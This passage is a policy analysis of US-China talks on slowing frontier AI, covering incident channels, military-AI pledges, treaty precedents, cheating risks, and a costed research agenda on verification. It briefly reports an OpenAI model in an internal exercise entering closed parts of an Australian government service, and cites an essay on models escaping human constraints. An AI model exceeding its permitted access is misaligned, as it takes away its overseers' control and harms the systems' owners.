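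Neither statement defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear what would be serious enough to report or what a report would contain. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the governments had still not explained who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It also reports that during an internal exercise in June, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government health statistics service that were closed to the public. The definition matters because if a model did this to a Chinese ministry, China might take it for an American attack.

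A Cold War agreement offers a better model. In 1971, eight years after setting up their hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and lead to war. The terms were narrow enough for an officer to know when to call. China and the United States have had trouble with hotlines before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

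Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader agenda in a speech on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. China's public summary listed neither subject. If the two countries do exchange testing methods, they will have started on the second of the three agreements that Amodei ranked, although exchanging methods is much easier than requiring every developer to use them.

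### What happened in Shenzhen

The November round of the dialogue may not have taken place as a separate meeting. Neither government had announced a date by 17 November. Bessent had said that the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue, so the United States may have counted it as the November round. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the presidents met for only an hour, and their opening remarks covered trade, farm exports and Iran.

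The clearest result on AI is that Trump and Xi agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use it, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than Xi and Biden's 2024 promise, which covered only the launch of nuclear weapons. However, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the new agreement would work. Bessent spoke of "major" military actions, and a government could decide for itself which ones are major. The agreement also leaves both countries free to develop AI as fast as they like.

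BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, reporting that the two leaders agreed to set minimum safety rules. This is probably an overstatement, because Bessent did not mention such rules when he listed the trip's achievements, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the two leaders as setting out contrasting approaches.

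In the same week, the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own. He also called a technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and said that competition would not affect the military understanding. That may be true of a promise that sets neither side back in the race, but a limit on development would directly restrict the lead that Bessent wants to protect.

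Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and they still have to settle its future and a set of tariff cuts. These two issues may well take up most of the meeting.

### What Trump and Chinese officials say about the danger

Trump has said different things to different audiences. In September he called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. In Shenzhen he told other leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation." Roytburg (2026) observes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that talks between the two countries went ahead even while Trump rejected guardrails in public.

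A president who can change his position within weeks might accept an agreement but might also abandon it. His condition about China is a better guide to whether he would agree than his mood. A limit on American companies alone would not meet that condition, but a mutual limit would if he believed that China was complying.

Chinese officials sound keener. At the White House in September, Xi urged Trump to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an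 intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

The essay is useful evidence because the party uses *Qiushi* more to explain its thinking to its own officials than to impress foreigners. It suggests that at least some people in the leadership see superintelligence as a danger to China too, which is what an assurance game requires. But China is behind, and the country that is behind has the most to gain from a slowdown. Chinese officials have not publicly offered to limit China's training runs or to admit inspectors. Either offer would be much stronger evidence than another warning.

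American law also makes a lasting agreement hard to secure. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate, so it would need support from both parties. A president can instead make an agreement with ordinary majorities in Congress, as Richard Nixon did with the SALT I limits on missiles, or on his own authority, which is quicker but leaves the agreement easier to undo. Barack Obama made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without a Senate vote on ratification, and Trump left it in 2018.

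### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The United Nations moves much more slowly. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Experts now have two years to write a text, so rules are very unlikely before the end of 2028. Governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

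Talks on autonomous weapons take place under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block progress even if rules have broad support. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that called for more talks. In the 1990s, some governments frustrated with the same forum negotiated a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside it in 14 months, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

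An agreement to slow frontier AI would have to begin with the United States and China, because only a few countries can build superintelligence at present and the danger would reach everyone. It would not work without those countries, whereas a landmine ban could work without every country because each one that gave up mines made its own fields safer. Other countries could join later, much as they did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose first draft came from the United States and the Soviet Union.

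### Public opinion

Americans are worried enough to support some kind of action. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac's question differed from the 2023 YouGov question that Roussel and colleagues cite, so comparing the two results does not show how much opinion has changed.

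People who say AI is moving too fast may not accept foreign inspectors in American data centres or a longer wait for new medicines. Opinion also differs between countries. A 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Chinese leaders are therefore probably under less public pressure to slow down, and they do not face competitive elections.

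In the early 1980s, about 70 percent of Americans supported a nuclear freeze, a mutual halt to building nuclear weapons, and in 1982 most of the states that held referendums on it voted in favour. President Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze, and it never happened. Historians still debate how much the freeze movement helped push him towards the negotiations that produced the INF Treaty in 1987. Public opinion on AI could similarly make it politically difficult for a president to refuse to negotiate, while leaving the terms to the president. But the INF Treaty came five years after the referendums, which would be a long time to wait for an agreement on frontier AI.

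### Whether China would cheat

The most common objection in Washington is that China would promise to slow down and then carry on in secret. This worry has a precedent in the September 2015 agreement between Xi and Obama that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye reported the next year that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, although the fall had begun in 2014. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

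That agreement had no inspections, and its main penalty was the threat of sanctions. It is good evidence against trusting a declaration about AI, but much weaker evidence against an agreement that puts inspectors in data centres. When scientists traced banned CFC emissions to eastern China, the government closed the plants. But a compute limit would be harder for China to keep than a ban on CFCs, because a breach could bring a decisive advantage.

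Chinese officials have reasons to doubt the United States as well. It has withdrawn from the ABM and INF treaties, from the Iran deal and twice from the Paris Agreement. It also has more advanced chips, so it would pull ahead faster than China would if it abandoned an agreement. China would need inspections at least as much as the United States would, though American advocates of an agreement tend to discuss them as a way to catch China cheating.

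### Whether to widen the lead first

Anthropic argued in May 2026, four months before Amodei's essay, that democracies should widen their lead over China first. A country with a large lead can slow down without being overtaken. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the race is most dangerous when the two states are nearly level. A larger lead might also persuade China that it cannot win and should settle for an agreement.

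The United States could widen its lead over China by racing, but if AI systems are already speeding up research, it might reach dangerous capabilities before the lead was long enough to be useful. Export controls could widen the lead without faster American research, but they also push China to build its own chip industry. Governments rarely accept limits that would keep them far behind, which is probably one reason the Soviet Union rejected the missile freeze proposed in 1964.

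A long lead also gives the leader less reason to want an agreement. An American government that believed it was two years ahead might prefer to finish first. The argument for widening the lead is therefore strongest if the government commits in advance to using the lead for safety, for instance through a law requiring companies to slow down once they are a stated distance ahead. The United States has made no such commitment.

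### Whether a global regime would concentrate power

An organisation strong enough to find secret AI projects anywhere could also do great harm if the wrong people controlled it. It would decide who could develop the most valuable technology. Established companies might use it to keep out newcomers, as Sacks suspects, and governments might use it to watch their critics. If the United States and China ran it together, every other country would depend on decisions it couldn't vote on.

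A race would also concentrate power. A company or government that built superintelligence first, and could control it, might answer to nobody, while two rivals sharing an inspectorate would at least check each other. To anyone who thinks a decisive winner is likely, a regime with known rules looks less dangerous than an unknown winner. Someone who expects several competitors to stay roughly level would reasonably prefer competition.

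The strength of the objection that a regime could abuse its powers depends largely on what those powers are. Inspectors who only count chips and measure computing have little opportunity to persecute anyone. But as better algorithms make limits on computing less effective, governments would be tempted to control research and small computers too, and those controls are far easier to abuse. The objection is therefore stronger the longer an agreement is supposed to last.

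### What a delay would cost

Slowing AI development could also delay medical cures. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, a slowdown would mean that some people die who would otherwise have lived.

About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would prevent 20 million of those deaths, an agreement that delays it by one year would result in the deaths of 20 million people, or 0.25 percent of the world's 8 billion. By this rough calculation, which counts only the lives of people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.25 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10 percent would need to believe that a year of extra research would remove more than one fortieth of it, while someone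 who puts it at 1 percent would need to believe it would remove more than a quarter.

The calculation leaves out several factors. Many of the people saved each year would be old and would gain fewer years of life than the average person would lose in a catastrophe, which favours delay. Counting future generations would favour it much more. Pacing also would not stop all medical progress, because researchers could keep using existing models and developers would keep improving them. But AI might also end poverty or slow ageing, and then each year of delay would do more harm than the deaths alone.

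The delay must also give safety researchers time they would not otherwise have. If American companies waited a year while a Chinese company built the same system without extra precautions, patients in the United States might wait longer for treatments and the danger would be no smaller.

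## What preliminary research has to find out, and in what order

A government department or foundation deciding whether to fund work on an agreement has to act on poor evidence. Some questions, such as how dangerous superintelligence would be, may stay in dispute for years, but a few researchers could answer others within months. A rough calculation helps show which answers are worth paying for.

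### What an agreement might be worth

Suppose the United States and China have a 10 percent chance of signing an agreement to limit frontier AI, and a signed agreement has a 40 percent chance of holding for as long as it is needed. Suppose also that an agreement that held would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points, say from 10 percent to 5. The expected reduction in risk is 0.10 × 0.40 × 5, or 0.2 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction would save 16 million lives on average.

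This leaves out two possible harms. An agreement that collapsed could leave the world worse off, for example if developers rushed to use chips they had accumulated. Campaigning for an agreement could do harm even if nobody signed one, for example by convincing a government that it was in a race. The table changes one input at a time, with both harms set to zero unless stated otherwise.

| Input | Illustrative range | Value at the low end, points | Value at the high end, points |
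|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of signature | 1% to 30% | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Chance that a signed agreement holds | 15% to 70% | 0.075 | 0.35 |
| Cut in risk if it holds | 0.5 to 15 points | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Added risk if it is signed and collapses | 0 to 3 points | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Added risk if nobody signs | 0 to 0.2 points | 0.20 | 0.02 |

An agreement would be worth less than 0.001 points if the first three inputs were all at the low end, and 3.15 points, about 4,000 times as much, if all three were at the high end. The estimate of 0.2 points is therefore a poor basis for a large investment.

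Across their plausible ranges, the chance that a treaty is signed and the amount it would cut risk each change the result by a factor of 30, while the chance that it holds changes the result by a factor of less than 5. The cut in risk depends largely on how dangerous AI is, which a study of treaties won't settle. Early research should therefore focus on the chance of signature, which is easier to study because it depends mostly on what two governments want. It should also examine the harm an unsuccessful campaign could do, even though the range for that harm looks small. The campaign would fail nine times out of ten, so an added risk of 0.22 percentage points from each failure would cancel the whole benefit.

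A funder's money would account for only part of the 0.2 points, since the governments might sign without its help. If $50 million raised the chance of signature from 10 to 11 percent, it would add 0.02 points. Better verification might do more because it could raise both the chance of signature and the chance that the agreement holds. If those rose to 12 percent and 50 percent, the value would rise from 0.2 to 0.3 points. A stricter agreement would cut the risk further but be harder to sign, so researchers should estimate all the inputs for one particular draft.

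### What earlier agendas asked

Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) suggested that states are more likely to cooperate on AI if they see large gains from an agreement, trust each other, agree on what compliance means, can check it quickly, would lose little if the other side cheated, and have little reason to cheat themselves. Dafoe thought AI compared poorly with other fields on everything except the gains and the trust. Work on limiting compute has since made it fairly clear what compliance could mean, and Egel and Vaynman's Cold War evidence suggests that trust matters less than Dafoe expected. Dafoe also asked whether great powers would ever give an international body enough authority to restrain them, which is still unresolved.

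In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019), Han, Pereira and Lenaerts planned to model the race itself, rewards and penalties that developers impose on one another, and rewards and penalties from an institution. Their first result was that when the prize is large, developers that always ignore safety usually take over. Even developers that start safely and then copy their opponent lose, because they fall behind at the start.

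*To regulate or not* and several other models have covered much of the work on the race itself, but the incentives need more study. One idea is for an institution to reward careful developers while they are rare, then switch to punishing careless ones once most are careful. Researchers also need real figures for the models, such as how much time a developer saves by skipping safety tests, and the companies are the best source.

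Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, listed about 400 questions and marked those they thought most important. They wanted a detailed design for an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. Their institute, MIRI, published its draft treaty six months later. Since then, Koopmanschap and Barten have made progress on finding the world's chips, Scher on controlling research as well as compute, and Finke on how to lift the limits.

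Other questions on the list remain largely open, including how long China or North Korea would need to make advanced chips in secret and how many false alarms governments should accept to stop in time. Barnett and Scher also asked whether the United States should pause alone at first, which would allow time for talks and show that it was serious, or pause only together with China.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published 23 recommendations in 2026 on the risks of automated AI research. It estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology for verifying how others use their AI chips. It wants government and industry to form a consortium to build test equipment, award prizes and eventually build a data centre whose work outsiders could verify. It also recommends using the American dialogue with China to draft shared guidelines on automated research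 and to discuss which verification methods each side would accept. The results the two governments have announced so far, mainly a channel for reporting incidents and a promise about military decisions, do not include verification.

### Studying the agreements that never happened

Writers on AI usually draw lessons from existing institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists their favourites, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's climate science panel and the physics laboratory CERN. MIRI's draft treaty also discusses precedents for its articles, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these show only that similar mechanisms are feasible and do not guarantee that they would work for AI. A list of existing treaties also cannot show how often governments tried the same thing and failed.

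This selection bias can make a useless feature look essential. Suppose scientists campaigned for 16 of 20 successful treaties, and also in 24 of 30 cases where no treaty followed. They campaigned in 80 percent of both groups, so nothing suggests that they made a difference, but a researcher who studied only the successes might conclude that they had. Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007) give a real example in *International Nonregimes*. Political scientists have credited networks of experts with helping to create environmental treaties, but experts were also active on coral reefs, where governments never began to negotiate.

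A better study would include problems governments never tried to solve by treaty, talks that dragged on without success, and talks that governments abandoned. Talks on information privacy had failed by the time Dimitrov and colleagues wrote. The European Union and the United States both expected to gain from common rules, but European governments saw privacy as a right for the state to protect, while American companies wanted to regulate themselves. An agreement on AI could fail for a similar reason, even between governments that both wanted one.

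Researchers can't study every treaty that doesn't exist, so Dimitrov and colleagues adopt the "possibility principle", which counts a missing agreement only if governments could realistically have reached it. The parties must have been able to gain from a deal, and at least one other condition must have favoured it. Dimitrov and colleagues also require at least three countries to have national policies on the subject. A study for AI should drop this three-country requirement because many arms agreements involve only two states.

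Some of the data already exists. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists all the arms control agreements proposed since 1945, including those that never took effect. Researchers would have to add possible agreements that nobody proposed, as well as industrial and scientific cases. They should also look beyond the United States and Russia. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, finds that a broader range of cases includes agreements reached in both tense and calm periods.

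Two people would then independently code each case for features such as the technology's value to civilians, the gap between the rivals and the ease of checking compliance. As far as possible, they would not know whether an agreement followed.

A study of 60 cases could detect only large effects. Suppose states reached agreement in 60 percent of 30 cases where compliance was easy to check, and in 30 percent of 30 cases where it was hard. The difference would be about 2.4 times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. If the rates were 45 and 30 percent, the difference would be only 1.2 times its standard error and could easily be chance.

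Such a study also couldn't rule out an agreement on AI. Even if none of 20 closely comparable cases had produced an agreement, the true rate of success could be as high as 14 percent (at the 95 percent confidence level). The study would be more useful for improving a draft agreement, by showing which terms distinguish the successes from the failures.

### What each government wants and how far apart they are

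To find out which game the United States and China are in, researchers could interview current and former officials in both countries and ask, for example, whether they would prefer a verified halt on both sides or a race that their country had a 60 percent chance of winning and that carried a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Changing the percentages until an official switches answers gives a rough measure of how much that official values winning. Finke describes a model of states' interests based on such beliefs but does not build it.

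The most important question to ask officials is what they would do if the rival had verifiably stopped, because their answers would show whether inspections could be enough or an agreement would also need rewards and penalties. Officials may not answer frankly, particularly in China, so researchers should compare the interviews with what each government spends and what it writes for its own officials.

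Estimates of the American lead are fairly close, around seven months in Finke's paper and eight in IFP's, but an agreement needs more than one average figure. Researchers could give the same unpublished tests to American and Chinese models and record how long each Chinese developer takes to match an American score, with separate results for programming, AI research and biology. They would have to average over several releases, because the gap widens whenever an American company releases a model and narrows when a Chinese company does. They should also estimate how much of China's progress comes from copying, since a pause by the leader would leave less to copy.

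A lead of a year or more might allow the United States to pause first and negotiate while still ahead. With a lead of a few months, both countries would probably have to pause together.

The same testing programme could help settle how quickly compute limits become obsolete. IFP thinks training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, compared with the threefold estimate used for MIRI's draft. At the faster rate, the draft's ceiling would have to fall a hundredfold in two years instead of just over four. The estimates differ partly because IFP's includes improvements made after a model's main training, but those improvements can also make a model dangerous.

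### Testing verification against cheats

Software can already recognise AI training from a data centre's electricity use when the operator is honest. IFP therefore proposes a contest in which operators try to cheat. Each team would get a small cluster of chips, using less than a megawatt, and make mock agreements with the others, such as a promise to run existing models but train no new ones. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught or for proving that another team had broken one.

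Simple prizes can also produce quick progress on narrower problems. The ZPrize competitions paid more than $4 million for faster versions of a cryptographic proof that could one day verify AI computations without revealing them. Average improvements ranged from 2.3-fold to 11.3-fold.

The number of cheating attempts limits how confident inspectors can be in their detection rate. If they caught three out of three, they could be 95 percent confident of catching more than 32 percent of similar attempts, the rate that deters cheating in Gan's model. To be equally confident of catching more than 90 percent, they would have to catch 29 out of 29. They would also have to catch cheating in time to respond.

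False alarms are just as important. If inspectors checked 500 data centres every month and 5 percent of the honest ones looked suspicious each time, there would be 300 false alarms a year. MIRI's draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

A trial would also help resolve a disagreement about how much the cost of monitoring matters. Coe and Vaynman leave the inspection budget out of their model because it is usually negligible compared with the cost of an arms race. In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring determines how long an agreement can last. Either could be right, because nobody has run an inspection system on this scale for AI.

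IFP concedes that contestants would be much weaker opponents than a national intelligence service. It also recognises that other governments may trust the technology less if the American government helped develop it, but thinks speed matters more. Putting speed first is a doubtful choice for an agreement with China, which would have to trust the equipment. Chinese engineers should examine the designs early, while they are still easy to change.

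### Negotiating before the governments do

In a negotiation exercise, former officials and AI researchers from both countries would bargain over a draft agreement for a few days. Organisers could repeat the exercise with different groups, changing one factor at a time, such as how reliable the inspections are. If 10 groups took part in each version, 8 agreements in one and 2 in the other would be informative, but a difference of 6 to 4 could easily be due to chance.

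A limit that applies only if AI research crosses a stated threshold is worth testing. IFP suggests such a limit could appeal to people who disagree about the danger, because someone who doubts the threshold will ever be reached gives up little by accepting the limit.

The people representing China in the exercises need to be Chinese. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva et al., 2018), a report on a Foresight Institute workshop, warns that Americans tend to picture China as a single actor with a single plan. It also recommends starting with cooperation on low-stakes issues and building a group of experts who trust one another and can coordinate quickly in a crisis. The exercises could help create such a group even if they produced no usable draft.

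Participants in a negotiation exercise don't answer to voters or generals, so the share of groups that reach agreement is a poor estimate of how likely governments are to agree. The exercises are better for identifying terms that one side will never accept.

### Harmful side effects and other uses of the money

Researchers could check whether past proposals made developers speed up, for instance by looking for a rush of large training runs before the European Union's rules on AI models took effect in 2025. Barnett and Scher ask whether restricting compute pushes researchers to improve algorithms faster. American export controls offer a natural experiment for comparing gains in algorithmic efficiency at affected Chinese companies with gains elsewhere.

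IFP also offers criteria for judging proposed policies. A policy should target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the use of existing AI, and be worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be harmless. It should also be hard to misuse and not disadvantage careful companies and countries. Declarations of large data centres would meet these criteria fairly well. MIRI's research ban would be easy to misuse, though compute limits may not last long without the ban.

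The main alternatives are technical safety research and domestic regulation. If spending $50 million on safety research would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, it would be a better investment than raising the chance that an agreement is signed by one percentage point. A panel of experts could estimate these figures for every option, using the same definition of catastrophe.

The options depend on one another. A pause is worth little unless safety researchers make good use of it, and a treaty needs domestic regulators to enforce it. IFP thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible now without new technology, though on its own it could disadvantage American companies against Chinese ones. The panel should therefore compare combinations, such as safety research with and without a pause.

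### An order of work

The hardware costs below are based on figures from IFP, which says an ideal cluster for developing verification equipment might cost tens of millions of dollars. IFP also cites a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a small secure data centre, so building one in each country might cost twice that. The other costs are rough guesses based on about $200,000 a year per researcher.

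| Question and method | Likely cost | Counts in favour | Counts against | What it would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does seeking an agreement do harm, and is the money better spent elsewhere? Study past proposals and ask experts to compare options | $0.4 million | Past proposals did not speed up development | Developers or governments sped up in response | Whether to campaign in public, or at all |
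| What distinguishes successful agreements from failed and missing ones? Code about 60 cases | $0.6 million | Some agreements restrained valuable private technology | Agreements worked only where nobody gave up much | The terms of the draft |
| What would each government accept? Interview officials | $0.8 million | Both would stop if the other did | One would race anyway | Whether to rely on inspections or add rewards and penalties |
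| How far ahead is the leader? Give all models the same unpublished tests | $1 million a year | Others could respond before a cheat overtook them | A cheat could win before anyone reacted | Who pauses first and how fast inspections must be |
| Can negotiators agree? Run 20 exercises | $2 million | Reliable inspections lead to more agreements | Groups refuse even with reliable inspections | Which draft to show governments |
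| Can inspectors catch cheats? Hold a contest on small clusters | Tens of millions of dollars | They catch most cheats, with few false alarms | Cheap tricks defeat them repeatedly | How intrusive inspections must be |
| Will both governments trust the results? Run a joint trial in each country | $75 million to $100 million | Both accept the same findings | Either refuses access | Whether to negotiate binding limits |

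The desk studies, tests and exercises would cost about $5 million in their first year. If they had a one in five chance of showing that $100 million of trials would be pointless, they would save $20 million on average.

Doing everything in sequence would take too long, because OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028 and verification equipment may take years to develop. The first five studies could run together over the first year, alongside small prizes for verification methods. The prizes are a fairly safe investment because the technology has other uses. For example, companies might use it to prove to one another that they had not trained their models on dangerous virology data. Funders could wait for the desk studies before paying for large clusters. Meanwhile, the two governments could use their dialogue to choose methods for a joint trial.

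If officials in either country would clearly race even after a verified halt by the other, and no practical reward or penalty would change that, funders should stop work on a treaty and move the money to safety research or domestic regulation. If computing clusters too small to detect could train dangerous models, funders should stop work on compute limits. Evidence that past proposals sped up the race would be a reason to end public campaigning, though technical work could continue quietly.

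A government's refusal to join a trial is a weaker reason to stop, because a new leader may reverse it, as Gorbachev reversed the Soviet refusal to allow inspections. After such a refusal, it would make sense to keep the equipment ready and ask again.
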